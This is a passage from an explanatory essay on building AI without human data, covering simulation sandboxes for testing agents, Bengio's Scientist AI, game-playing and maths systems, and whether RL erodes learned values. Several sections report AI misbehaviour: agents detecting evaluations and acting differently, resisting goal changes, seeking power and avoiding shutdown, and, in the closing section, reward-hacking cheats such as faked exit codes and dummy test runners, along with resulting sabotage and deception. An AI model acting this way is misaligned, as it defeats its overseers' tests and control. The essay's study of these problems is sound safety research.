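Ineffable Intelligence plans to train its agents in simulations, where they would learn to achieve goals and work together. Silver told WIRED that this will help with safety because the developers can watch how an agent treats others, including "lesser intelligences", though he said little about what the simulations would be like. Wojciech Czarnecki, a cofounder, has relevant experience from work on agents that learned to play capture the flag in teams, according to Kahn. But teammates want the same result, so success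 in such a game is weak evidence of how an agent would treat weaker beings that got in its way.

Jake Cannell described a similar plan in much more detail in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022). A simbox is a simulation that also serves as a sandbox, a closed environment for testing software that nobody yet trusts. LOVE stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment". The plan works roughly like this:

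1. Developers create a society of agents in a virtual world without computers. Magic takes the place of technology, so the agents can still make inventions and discover dangerous powers.
2. The agents grow up there and learn to survive, cooperate and compete.
3. Human judges score how well each agent treats the others, and can also inspect its thoughts and memories. The agents never receive the scores, so they can't learn to please the judges.
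4. In the final test, the most successful agent can either give its life to resurrect and empower all the others or rule the world permanently at their expense.
5. The developers choose the design that did best and train a new agent of that design for the real world.

Cannell also suggests asking the other agents, including the dead ones, which winner's world they would like to come back to. This would give the developers a second opinion from the agents affected by the winner's decisions.

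In Cannell's proposal, agents would start with a selfish drive for empowerment, which is roughly the ability to influence what happens next. Researchers often measure it as the mutual information between an agent's actions and its later observations. An agent that can choose freely among four doors leading to different rooms has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment over its next step, while an agent in a locked cell has none. Cannell doesn't expect agents to become kind just by living together. As they matured, developers would connect their motivation to what they had learned about others' goals, so that they came to value other agents' empowerment and would want, for example, to unlock another agent's cell.

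Timing this change would be difficult. Cannell notes that an agent made altruistic too early may not learn enough, and that waiting too long could produce powerful selfish agents. *Blog post review* (2022) adds that an agent might resist a late change to its goals.

### What good behaviour in a simulation would show

Suppose the developers think an agent is equally likely to be kind or ruthless. They put it in a situation where a kind agent would always behave well and a ruthless one would do so 20% of the time. If it behaves well, the chance that it is kind rises to 83%. If it behaves well in five such independent tests, the chance rises to 99.97%. But if a ruthless agent suspected a test and behaved well every time, the chance would stay at 50% however many tests the developers ran.

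So the tests are informative only if the agent doesn't know about them. Cannell devotes much of his essay to religion for this reason. An agent that believed kindness was rewarded in an afterlife would have a selfish reason to be kind, so he wants the designers to give their worlds belief systems without judgement after death.

The best safety argument for avoiding human data may be that an agent that had never encountered the idea of a computer would find it much harder to recognise a test. LLMs are trained on a great deal of text about AI and how people test it, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Yoshua Bengio, Oliver Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that AI systems can tell when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour.

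Silver is also right to look at how agents treat lesser intelligences. If Byrnes is right about ruthless agents, an agent may be kind to its equals only because of what they could do in return. A better test would give the agent power over beings that couldn't retaliate and whose interests conflicted with its reward.

The simulation would have to be large and detailed for this to work. The reviewer thinks a small village would expose many kinds of psychopathy but wouldn't show how an agent treats groups it doesn't belong to. A world with few resources might also make an agent less ambitious than it would be in ours. Cannell estimates that a cluster of 1,000 graphics processors could run 100 to 1,000 agents in real time or faster, but only if they shared most of their skills and memories. Agents with so much in common would be a poor test of how an agent treats strangers.

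A commenter on the review argues that the test is also useless unless the simulated inhabitants are enough like people, and doubts that developers could create such inhabitants without copying human minds into computers. LLMs could perhaps play the inhabitants, and Cannell's simplest simbox is a text adventure run by an LLM. But then the agent would learn about people from a model trained on human writing, which is what Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to avoid.

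Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a ruthless design will pass by luck. Suppose each ruthless design had a 1% chance of doing so. If the developers tried 100 of them and kept any that passed, they would have a 63% chance of keeping at least one. They could reduce this risk by saving some tests for the end and not using those results to revise the designs.

Even an agent that cared about everyone in its simulation might not care about humans, who could seem very strange to it. This would be goal misgeneralization. Another weakness in Cannell's plan is that the agent that enters the real world is a new one with a different upbringing, so the tests would have to show that the design reliably produces kind agents, not just that it did so once.

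A bad result would be easier to interpret than a good one. If an agent enslaved its neighbours when it thought nobody could stop it, the developers would have a strong reason not to release it. Simulations are therefore more useful for rejecting dangerous designs than for proving a design safe.

### What an agent could learn about its makers

Cannell thinks an agent's knowledge limits what it can do, however good its learning algorithm is. A genius raised in a village in 400 BCE might at best become a Plato, but would more likely become a farmer. An agent raised in a world without computers would lack the concepts it needed to suspect it was in a simulation.

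This is plausible for agents of roughly human ability. The reviewer is fairly confident that researchers could contain such agents if that were their top priority, but moderately worried about what would happen when containment competed with other goals. Cannell accepts that a superintelligence might in theory work out the rough shape of the outside world from one short simulated life, but he thinks this would take about as much computing power as a whole civilisation.

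Any simulation reveals something about its makers. Writers and LLMs would design Cannell's worlds, so the worlds would reflect human stories and interests. An agent might also find clues in its own workings that it is in training. Researchers at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, have discussed whether a network could distinguish training from use by the kind of random disturbance that developers add to it. For example, developers sometimes switch off random parts of a network during training, and sometimes add a different sort of noise when they run it. If a network could sense the difference, even a perfectly convincing world might not hide from it that it was in training.

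The larger difficulty is that developers want the agent to be useful, and an agent trained in a world that runs on magic could hardly discover new science for ours. Either the simulation has to resemble reality closely, which would let the agent learn more about its makers, or the agent has to learn about reality after leaving the simulation. In the second case, it would know far more than it did when the developers tested it.

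A social simulation would also weaken the protection that comes from ignorance. Cannell expects agents that live together to learn to predict each other's emotions, intentions and plans, and he considers this essential. But agents that can predict each other can also deceive each other, like the squirrels in *Reward is enough*, even if they have never seen human text. An agent with years of practice at deceiving other agents might quickly learn to mislead people.

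### Bengio's alternative to imitation and reward

Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks and LawZero's scientific director, agrees that human data can be dangerous. He and his colleagues argue that a system trained to imitate people may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then rewards answers for their effect on the person judging them, which can encourage flattery. They call the resulting goal-directed behaviour, which the designers never specified, "implicit agency".

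Michael Cohen co-wrote the paper, and he and Hutter argued in 2025 that pure imitation would probably not cause human extinction. That is compatible with the paper's view, since a system with human drives could do a lot of harm without killing everyone.

Bengio and colleagues think maximising reward is dangerous too, so they do not think removing human data would solve the problem. Like Byrnes, they expect a capable reward maximiser to seek power and avoid being turned off. A self-taught agent might develop ambitions of its own, even without copying human ones. Their argument therefore counts against both LLMs and Silver's approach.

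His proposed alternative, Scientist AI, would learn from human text without imitating it and would make predictions without trying to achieve anything. Before training, developers would convert most of the text into records of who said what. "This drug is safe" would become "the manufacturer said that this drug is safe". The system would have to estimate whether the drug is safe as part of explaining why the manufacturer said so.

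Suppose half of all new drugs are safe, makers of safe drugs always call them safe, and makers of unsafe drugs call them safe 80% of the time. An imitator asked to write a manufacturer's statement would call the drug safe 90% of the time (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8). Given that statement, Scientist AI would estimate only a 56% chance that the drug is safe (0.5 / 0.9). If an independent trial with 90% accuracy then found the drug safe, its estimate would rise to 92%. These estimates follow Bayes' rule, which developers would train the system to approximate across an enormous number of statements.

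Scientist AI's training would also never reward it for the effects of its answers. A system rewarded whenever its published forecasts of bank failures came true could learn to make alarming forecasts that cause customers to withdraw their money and bring the bank down. Scientist AI would train on a fixed set of data, and nothing that happened after it gave an answer would affect that training run. Bengio and colleagues call this kind of training "consequence-invariant". The system could still predict that publishing a forecast would cause panic.

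A separate program would control how the predictions are used. Before releasing an answer, it would query the predictor for the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. It would convert each probability p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and withhold the answer if releasing it raised the log-odds by more than a set threshold. For example, if releasing an answer raised the chance of harm from 1% to 5%, the log-odds would rise by about 1.65, so a program with a threshold of 1 would withhold the answer.

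This safeguard would fail if the predictor itself were dangerous and underestimated the harm. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the probability that training produces such a predictor is at most

C × R

To define R, they group all possible predictors by score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, before training favours some predictors over others. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a group. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion.

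They expect R to be tiny because the harms they have in mind would require many coordinated errors. If a plan needed the predictor to miss the danger in 20 separate safety questions, and the predictor had a 1% chance of missing it in each, it would miss all 20 by accident only once in 10⁴⁰ tries. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers.

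The most worrying assumption is the one about C. Almost no random network can predict anything well, yet training is extremely good at finding the rare ones that can. Grouping predictors by their score solves part of this problem, leaving only the question of whether training favours dangerous predictors over equally accurate safe ones. It might do so by accident, for instance if a network that predicts human plans well also tends to form plans of its own. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a network would have to reveal its planning in its explanations or keep making coordinated errors, which would hurt its score. They accept that it might hold beliefs it can't put into words, and that they have not fully solved this problem.

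The proposal is still theoretical. Bengio and colleagues specify what converting text into records must achieve but don't give a finished algorithm for it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the proof as a formal case that rests on assumptions and says the team has proposed experiments to test them. The case doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or the safety of larger agents that use the predictor.

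That last exclusion matters because a predictor that only answers questions could not do all the work people want from AGI. LawZero is already researching ways to build agents on top of Scientist AI. It also wants to use Scientist AI to check actions proposed by other AI systems and block any that are too harmful. In principle, Scientist AI could screen a self-taught agent's actions, but it would have to predict the effects of plans that might be unlike anything in the human record.

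## How far AI has got without human data

Board games suit learning from scratch unusually well because programmers can write down the rules exactly and every game has a result. Researchers have also tried it in video games, tasks that involve other people, and mathematics. It has sometimes worked, but it has usually needed more human help than AlphaGo Zero received.

### StarCraft and Minecraft

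In the video game StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and control hundreds of units in real time, and each player sees only part of the map. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that DeepMind's program AlphaStar had about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. It began by imitating recorded human games, which put it above 84% of ranked human players. After 44 days of RL against a league of other AI players, it was above 99.8% of ranked human players.

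Vinyals and colleagues used human games because new strategies were hard to find by trial and error. Suppose a program has learned to fight with ground units. It might do better with aircraft, but only once it could build and fly them well, which takes a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps. Its first attempts lose games, so RL teaches it to stop building aircraft.

Human games influenced AlphaStar's RL in three ways. They provided the starting policy. The designers also penalised the program for departing from the imitator, and sometimes rewarded it for following a strategy from a human game, such as the order in which the player put up buildings. In a smaller experiment, with one map and one type of match, Vinyals and colleagues compared versions that used more and more of this help:

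| How the program learned | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| RL without human data | 149 |
| Imitation of human games only | 936 |
| RL starting from the imitator | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from the imitator | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

On this scale, a bot that never acts scores 0 and the game's own "very easy" bot scores 418, so AlphaStar without human data was worse than a very weak opponent. Without the penalty, RL that started from the imitator scored only 84 points more than pure imitation. Most of the improvement came with the penalty, which kept the program trying the kinds of things people do.

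This is strong evidence that human data can matter a great deal. But each version had only 10 billion steps to learn, and a better exploration method might have helped the one that started from scratch. Several of Ineffable Intelligence's founders know from AlphaStar how badly learning from scratch can work.

Learning from scratch did much better in Minecraft, an open-world game in which researchers had long tried to get an AI to find a diamond. A player has to obtain 12 items in sequence, starting with wood and ending with an iron pickaxe and the diamond, which takes experienced people about 20 minutes. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the program DreamerV3 found diamonds in all ten of its training runs without any human examples. Each run took nine days on one graphics processor and covered 100 million steps, or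 nearly 1,400 hours of play. An earlier system that started from human play needed 720 processors for nine days.

DreamerV3 learns a world model from its own experience and then practises inside it. It starts from a situation it remembers, imagines the next 16 steps, and uses its value function to estimate the reward beyond that. It can therefore practise far more than it plays. Its aim is to maximise

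R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is 0.997. A reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 5% of its full value (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). A diamond 20 minutes away, or 24,000 steps, would count for practically nothing.

DreamerV3 had no human training examples, but its reward and its environment contained a fair amount of human knowledge. It received a reward for each of the 12 items, so people had already worked out the intermediate goals, even though they didn't show the program how to reach them. They also gave it ready-made crafting actions, and they made blocks break faster because a program acting at random would almost never hold down a button for hundreds of steps in a row.

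The same program, with the same settings, did well on more than 150 other tasks, including Atari games and simulated robots. In further tests, its performance depended mostly on learning to reconstruct what it saw and much less on learning to predict rewards. This is encouraging for self-taught AI, because an agent can learn from everything it sees, even when rewards are rare.

Its successor, Dreamer 4, used human data. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on 2,541 hours of play by paid contractors and didn't let it practise in the game. It learned a world model from the recordings, imitated the players, and then improved by RL inside the model, with a penalty for departing from the behaviour it had learned by imitation. It found diamonds in 0.7% of 1,000 test games and made an iron pickaxe in 29%, compared with 11% for an agent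 built on Gemma 3, a general-purpose model that Google had trained on far more data.

The two programs' results are not comparable, because Dreamer 4 had to use an ordinary mouse and keyboard and could not learn from its own mistakes in the real game. Hafner and colleagues chose this harder problem with robots in mind, since practising with a half-trained robot is slow and can be unsafe. Dreamer 4 also learned mostly from video without recorded actions. When given the players' mouse and keyboard actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, it predicted the effects of actions nearly as well as when given them for every hour.

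If people have to choose the rewards for intermediate steps, a self-taught system can't go far beyond what they already understand. Curiosity might replace those rewards. In the simplest version, an agent predicts what it will see next and earns a reward equal to the size of its error, so it seeks out what it can't yet predict. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 rewards of this general kind, using agents that explored without a set task. The researchers then tested whether the resulting world models were good enough to train an agent for a particular task before the agent had practised it.

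In simulated bodies that had to walk, balance or reach for things, many of these agents matched ones trained on the task from the start. In Craftax, a simple game modelled on Minecraft, the best reached only 51% of the task-trained agent's score after 5 million steps. Several methods that beat random exploration in the simulated bodies did no better than it in Craftax. Keller and colleagues also found that elaborate kinds of curiosity often did no better than simple ones. Curiosity can therefore replace a designer's rewards in simple movement tasks, but so far only partly in Craftax.

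### Playing with people

AlphaGo Zero never needed to know how people play, for a reason that goes beyond its skill. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, there is a best guaranteed result:

v = max over x of min over y of u(x, y)

Here x is the program's strategy, y is its opponent's, and u is the program's average score. A program that finds the best x will score at least v on average against any opponent, however strange their style. It can look for that strategy by playing against itself.

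There is no such guarantee in cooperative tasks. Suppose two cooks work in a narrow, ring-shaped kitchen. They do equally well if both walk clockwise or both anticlockwise, but they collide if they go in opposite directions. A program that practises with copies of itself will settle on one direction by chance. It will then work perfectly with those copies but badly with anyone who prefers the other direction.

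Carroll and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, used a version of the cooking game Overcooked to test how well agents trained by self-play work with people. The agents did very well with copies of themselves. When paired with a program that imitated human players, they did significantly worse than agents trained to play with such a program. They also did worse with real people, though the difference was smaller. Much of the other agents' advantage came from adapting to what their partner did.

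Later researchers tried to solve the problem without human data by giving agents more varied partners. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes one method, Fictitious Co-Play, which trains an agent with many self-taught partners that started from different random weights, along with earlier, less skilled versions of them. Another method, CoMeDi, creates partners that work badly with one another, so that their habits are likely to differ. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports that in a study with 25 people in a ring-shaped kitchen, the CoMeDi agent scored higher on average than an expert human partner, though the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). The habits of an ordinary self-play agent suited only half of the situations in which habits mattered.

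A 2026 method, CECP, varies the Overcooked kitchens as well as the partners an agent trains with. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reports that CECP did best when 73 people played with agents trained by six methods. So a self-taught agent can learn to work with strangers if its designers give it enough variety. But Overcooked is a small game in which players can form few habits, and nobody knows how much variety an agent would need to work in an office or a hospital ward.

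Training with varied partners doesn't help an agent work with a person who wants something none of those partners wanted. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a player who dislikes onions and makes tomato soup, although it takes many more moves. All the self-taught partners had learned to make onion soup, because it was the quickest way to earn the reward. An agent that had practised only with them spoiled the player's tomato soup, and more practice of the same kind wouldn't have helped.

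Diplomacy is a harder test. Seven players each command a European power and give their orders simultaneously, and a player often needs a rival's support to win territory. Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta trained agents for a version in which the players can't talk (*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, 2021). Agents that learned from scratch reached superhuman play in a two-player variant, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

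The same approach failed to produce an agent that played well with other players in the full game. One self-taught agent playing against six that had learned from human games won less than an equal share, one-seventh. A single agent trained on human games did even worse against six self-taught ones. Each group had settled on its own way of playing, which worked well only among players who shared it. Bakhtin and colleagues took this as evidence that self-play alone may not be enough for superhuman play in Diplomacy.

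A year later, in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), Bakhtin and colleagues first trained a model to imitate people. They then used RL with a penalty for departing from that model's play, much like the penalty that LLM developers use. The penalty kept the agent's play understandable to people and made its predictions of what people would do more realistic. Two versions of the agent played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Both had a higher average score than every person who played more than two games.

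This is a more serious problem for the self-taught route than the one in StarCraft, where a faster computer or a better exploration method might eventually have found the missing strategies. In Diplomacy, a self-taught agent can learn to play perfectly with copies of itself and still have no way to find out how people play. It would have to practise with people, as Silver and Sutton want their agents to do, but people can't play millions of games. An AGI would need to negotiate, teach and work in teams, so a developer who leaves out human data at the start will probably have to supply it later.

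### Mathematics and code

In mathematics, a proof is correct or incorrect whatever people think of it. DeepMind's AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A correct proof earns a reward, so the system can learn from millions of attempts without a human judge. AlphaProof was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Silver and Sutton say it learned to prove theorems quite differently from human mathematicians.

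AlphaProof generated about a thousand proofs of its own for every human one it had started with, but it also relied on people for its initial training text and most of its practice problems. Hubert and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, say that its network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text. Another model then translated about a million problems written by people into some 80 million Lean versions for it to practise on. At the 2024 Olympiad it solved three of the six problems, which was enough for a silver medal when combined with the results of a separate geometry program. For the hardest problems, it spent days practising on variants it had generated itself.

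DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the LLM that went straight from pretraining to RL, improved substantially without worked examples of reasoning to copy. Guo and colleagues tested it on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. During RL, the share of questions it answered correctly rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When it answered each question many times and its most common answer was used, it reached 86.7%.

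People still had to supply R1-Zero's questions. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a model write its own. One copy of the model proposes a task about a short computer program, and the same model then tries to solve it. It might have to predict the program's output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits some examples. A computer runs the code to check the answer. If the solver succeeds in a fraction s of its attempts, the proposer's reward is

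1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1.

The proposer gets a reward of 0.75 for a task that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts, and nothing for an impossible or trivial task. It therefore learns to set the hardest tasks that the solver can still sometimes solve. The tasks become harder as the solver improves, roughly as a Go program that trains by playing itself faces a stronger opponent as it improves.

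With this method, a 7-billion-parameter model gained about 10 percentage points on an average of coding and mathematics tests and slightly outperformed similar models trained on problems chosen by people. But the "zero" in the paper's title refers only to the RL stage, because the models had already learned to program from human code. A network with random weights would generate meaningless strings of symbols, almost none of which would run. The more capable models also gained more from the method. A 3-billion-parameter model gained about 6 points, and a 14-billion-parameter model gained about 13.

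Self-made problems can also become repetitive. In *Learnable Curricula via Self-Play for Verifiable Reasoning Tasks*, a student project at Stanford, Wen rewarded a model for proposing problems that taught it a lot, and the model soon settled on a narrow range. After Wen rewarded variety and mixed in some problems from a curated collection, the model did as well as one trained on the whole collection, while still writing most of its own problems.

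Several groups are also having LLM agents learn more from their own experience. The Decoder reports that researchers at Meta and Ohio State University trained agents on human demonstrations and also had them try other actions and learn from the results, without any external reward. In November 2026, the start-up Induction Labs went further and let a model choose what to explore in a computer terminal, where users type commands. IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026) reports that the model reached up to five times more diverse situations. The resulting world model outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on a terminal test. Sol belongs to a family of models that OpenAI introduced in June, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.6 to challenge Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

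The Induction Labs result is promising for curiosity-driven learning, especially after the Craftax results. But IBTimes UK reports only that the model used no human-supervised data "in that stage", so it may have learned from human data earlier. We might also expect a specialist model that has explored terminals to predict them better than a general model, so the result is weak evidence about other tasks.

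Artificial training data differs from experience, though people often discuss the two together. When developers train a model on answers that another LLM wrote, they still use human data indirectly, because that LLM learned from people. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* says that such data has largely replaced human-written answers as examples of how to follow instructions. Results are mixed for judging which answer is better, and tests of a model's ability still need human checks. People often do the first work on a new ability, and developers then extend that work with artificial data.

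### Does RL add ability or bring it out?

R1-Zero's improvement looks like new ability, but the pretrained model might already have been able to solve those problems occasionally. Yue and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave pretrained models and their RL-trained versions many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

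pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a pretrained model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a test. With one attempt at each, it solves 2% of them on average, and with 256 attempts it solves 99.4%. If RL produces a model that always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the rest, that model scores 40 times higher with one attempt, but the pretrained model solves more problems with 256.

Real models showed a less extreme version of this pattern. The RL-trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the pretrained models usually solved more problems when both had many. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL had made the models more reliable at reasoning they could already do but had narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Training on a stronger model's worked answers, by contrast, extended that range.

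AI Fire's *The Day AI Started Thinking Alone* reports that a Harvard team improved a pretrained model's reasoning without further training and matched models trained with reinforcement learning (RL). Their method, power sampling, raises the probability of each complete answer to a power, which makes the answers the model already favors even more likely. If a model gives two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, raising both to the fourth power and rescaling gives 84% and 16%. If this is enough to match RL, RL may also work by making the model's favored answers more likely.

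Some of the pretrained models' successes after many attempts may have been lucky guesses. Every answer on the AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses at a question have a 64% chance of including the right answer. Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand and found valid solutions. But *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, and by that measure the RL-trained model stayed ahead on the AIME however many attempts each model got.

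More RL may also produce a different result. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, including logic puzzles. It learned to solve some tasks that the pretrained model had failed in every attempt. So Yue and colleagues' finding probably applies better to the fairly short RL runs they studied than to RL in general.

The two views are less opposed than they sound. Suppose a proof needs ten steps, and a pretrained model has a 1% chance of getting each one right. It would find the whole proof once in 10²⁰ attempts on average, so in practice it can't. If RL on easier problems raises the chance for each step to 90%, the model finds the proof in about 35% of attempts. RL can therefore make a model able to solve problems that were practically out of reach, just by making it more reliable at steps it could already sometimes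 get right.

### New mathematics from models trained on human text

By late 2026, LLM-based systems had found a great deal of new mathematics. In October, Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. 3-SAT is a standard problem in which a computer has to find values for n true-or-false variables that satisfy a list of conditions. Many computer scientists had built their work on the assumption that any general method must take time that grows exponentially with n. An internal version of Claude found the core of a faster method without human input. OpenAI's AI refuted the same assumption with a computer-checked proof.

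*Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that another system, which an organisation called PSI runs on an unreleased Anthropic model, had proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computers by its third day of work. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results.

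Training on human data therefore does not limit a system to what humans know. The 3-SAT result is an especially clear case, because a system that only repeated experts' beliefs would have said the method was unlikely to exist. Silver and Sutton could reply that their essay says only that imitating people is unlikely to produce superhuman intelligence "in isolation", and these systems do much more than imitate.

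They could add that RL was decisive, and that a proof checker provides the kind of grounded reward they recommend. Industry analysts also see RL as the main source of recent progress. Kourabi and Patel wrote in *RL Environments and RL for Science* (January 2026) that major gains in ability were coming from using more computing power for RL, though developers were still improving pretraining.

This answer is hard to test because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how much of these models' training was RL. DeepSeek has given figures for an older model, R1-Zero. Its RL took about 101,000 hours of processor time, less than 4% of the roughly 2.7 million used to pretrain its base model. RL's share is probably much larger in the models of 2026. But computing time is a poor measure of importance, since RL raised R1-Zero's AIME score fivefold with that small amount.

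Pretraining and RL may both have been necessary for the mathematical results of 2026. A pretrained model would probably fail to complete a long proof if it hadn't also been trained with RL. RL alone would start from random symbols and might never produce a proof to reward. No system that learned from scratch has done comparable mathematics. The results are therefore very good evidence for combining human data with RL, and they weaken the argument that developers have to give up human data to get the full benefit of RL. They don't rule out that a self-taught system could eventually go further.

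Mathematics also makes this combination look better than it is, because proofs are quick and easy to check. Scientists usually have to decide what to measure and what form an answer might take. *Unsatz* (2026) tests whether AI agents can make discoveries without being told that form, in 80 simulated worlds from 20 domains. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of them and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, while none of the other seven agents solved more than 24. Twenty-six of the worlds were not solved by any agent. The best LLM-based agents can thus make discoveries by experiment as well as by proof, but they are far less reliable at experiment.

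### The 1911 test

The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Hassabis had proposed a more demanding test. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915. This would turn Silver and Sutton's thought experiment about the ideas of past centuries into an actual experiment. If they are right about imitation, a model that only imitated the physicists of 1911 would keep explaining gravity in Newton's terms.

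Gradient Flow's *What Comes After Language Models* describes the researcher Tom Zahavy's argument that a capable AI might derive Einstein's equations of general relativity if given the underlying principle, but that inventing the principle would be harder. Zahavy suggests giving an AI an interactive world model to use as a laboratory, where it could try things out and form new hypotheses. This is close to what Silver and Sutton want, though nobody has shown that it would work.

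The test's cutoff date matters because Einstein published the central idea of general relativity well before he completed the theory in 1915. He realised in 1907 that nobody in a small enough laboratory can tell the effects of gravity from those of acceleration. A model trained on everything known in 1911 would have had this idea in its training data. Passing the test would show that the model could develop a new principle into a complete theory, which would be remarkable, but not that it could invent the principle. A 1906 cutoff would test both abilities.

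A failure would be harder to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than today's LLMs train on, so the model might simply be too weak. Developers would also have to keep later knowledge out of the RL stage, including the choice of problems, because someone who knows general relativity could easily choose exercises that lead towards it. The fairest version would compare three systems with the same computing power: one that only imitates the old texts, one that is also trained with RL, and one that starts from nothing and has to rediscover Newtonian physics by experiment before it can improve on it.

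## Whether values learned from people survive reinforcement learning

Nobody can test a general self-taught system for honesty or kindness, because nobody has built one. AlphaGo Zero knew nothing about people, so it had no values about them to measure. The nearest evidence comes from LLMs trained with increasing amounts of RL. If RL tends to remove what a model learned from human text, then that text protects people less than supporters of human-grounded development hope. A developer who starts without human data gives up something valuable if the good habits last.

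Even an LLM that undergoes a great deal of RL is first trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so these experiments can't show how RL would shape a system that started from random weights. Some of an LLM's bad behaviour may also come from the human writing, and a self-taught system might not share it. The experiments are better suited to the narrower question of how well habits from earlier training persist when a flawed reward reinforces bad behaviour.

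### How cheating on code can spread

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They worked in three stages:

1. They took a pretrained model and gave it knowledge of several ways to cheat on programming tasks, either by training it on invented articles about them or by describing them in its instructions.
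2. They trained the model with RL on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training, choosing tasks on which cheating would earn the reward.
3. Once the model had learned to cheat, they tested how it behaved in other situations.

One of the cheats is to end the program before any tests run, with an exit code that the grading software reads as success. Another is to return an object that counts as equal to whatever the test compares it with.

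The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began doing things nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and pretending to share its developers' goals. When the researchers had it work on software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the software 12% of the time. This is an example of emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour becomes misaligned much more broadly.

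Yudelson and Ivanov report in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and changing the instructions that the model sees during RL. The last, called inoculation prompting, gives the model permission to cheat. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) includes a typical wording: "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity". The instructions add that this will help the developers understand their training tasks better. With such permission, Anthropic's model cheated just as much, but its misalignment elsewhere fell by 75–90%.

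This matches the insecure-code experiment that Marks and colleagues discuss, in which explicitly asking for bad code also stopped the harm from spreading. The remedy works only if the model understands what permission means, so it could not help a self-taught system that had not yet learned this.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Other researchers could not check Anthropic's experiment directly, because the model and the training tasks are private. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models, two versions of Olmo 3 and two of OpenAI's gpt-oss (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026). When the instructions described the cheats but asked the models not to use them, all four still learned to cheat in most of the set-ups. When the models had only read invented articles about the cheats,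 only the two Olmo models learned to cheat.

The cheating spread to other kinds of misbehaviour less than it had in Anthropic's experiment. Golechha and colleagues averaged each model's rate of misbehaviour over six tests. The highest average among the models that had only read the articles was 12.8%, and 10.8 points of that came from a single test, in which the model framed a colleague 65% of the time. Giving the models permission to cheat had some effect, but the results were much less clear than Anthropic's. In two of the models, the articles had already raised the misalignment score before any RL.

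Yudelson and Ivanov left out both the articles and the hints. They trained gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 with RL on a wide range of coding tasks, and the models found many cheats for themselves. Gpt-oss often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning and learned to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Both models then cheated more on tasks they had never seen, including a chess game against Stockfish. But they almost never misbehaved on the six tests Anthropic had used, except for one that Kimi sometimes failed both before and after the training.

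The table compares the Anthropic experiment, the British runs that used only articles, and the runs in which the models had no help:

| Model | How it knew about the cheats | Did it learn to cheat? | Average misbehaviour on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's model | Articles or instructions | Yes | High on all the tests |
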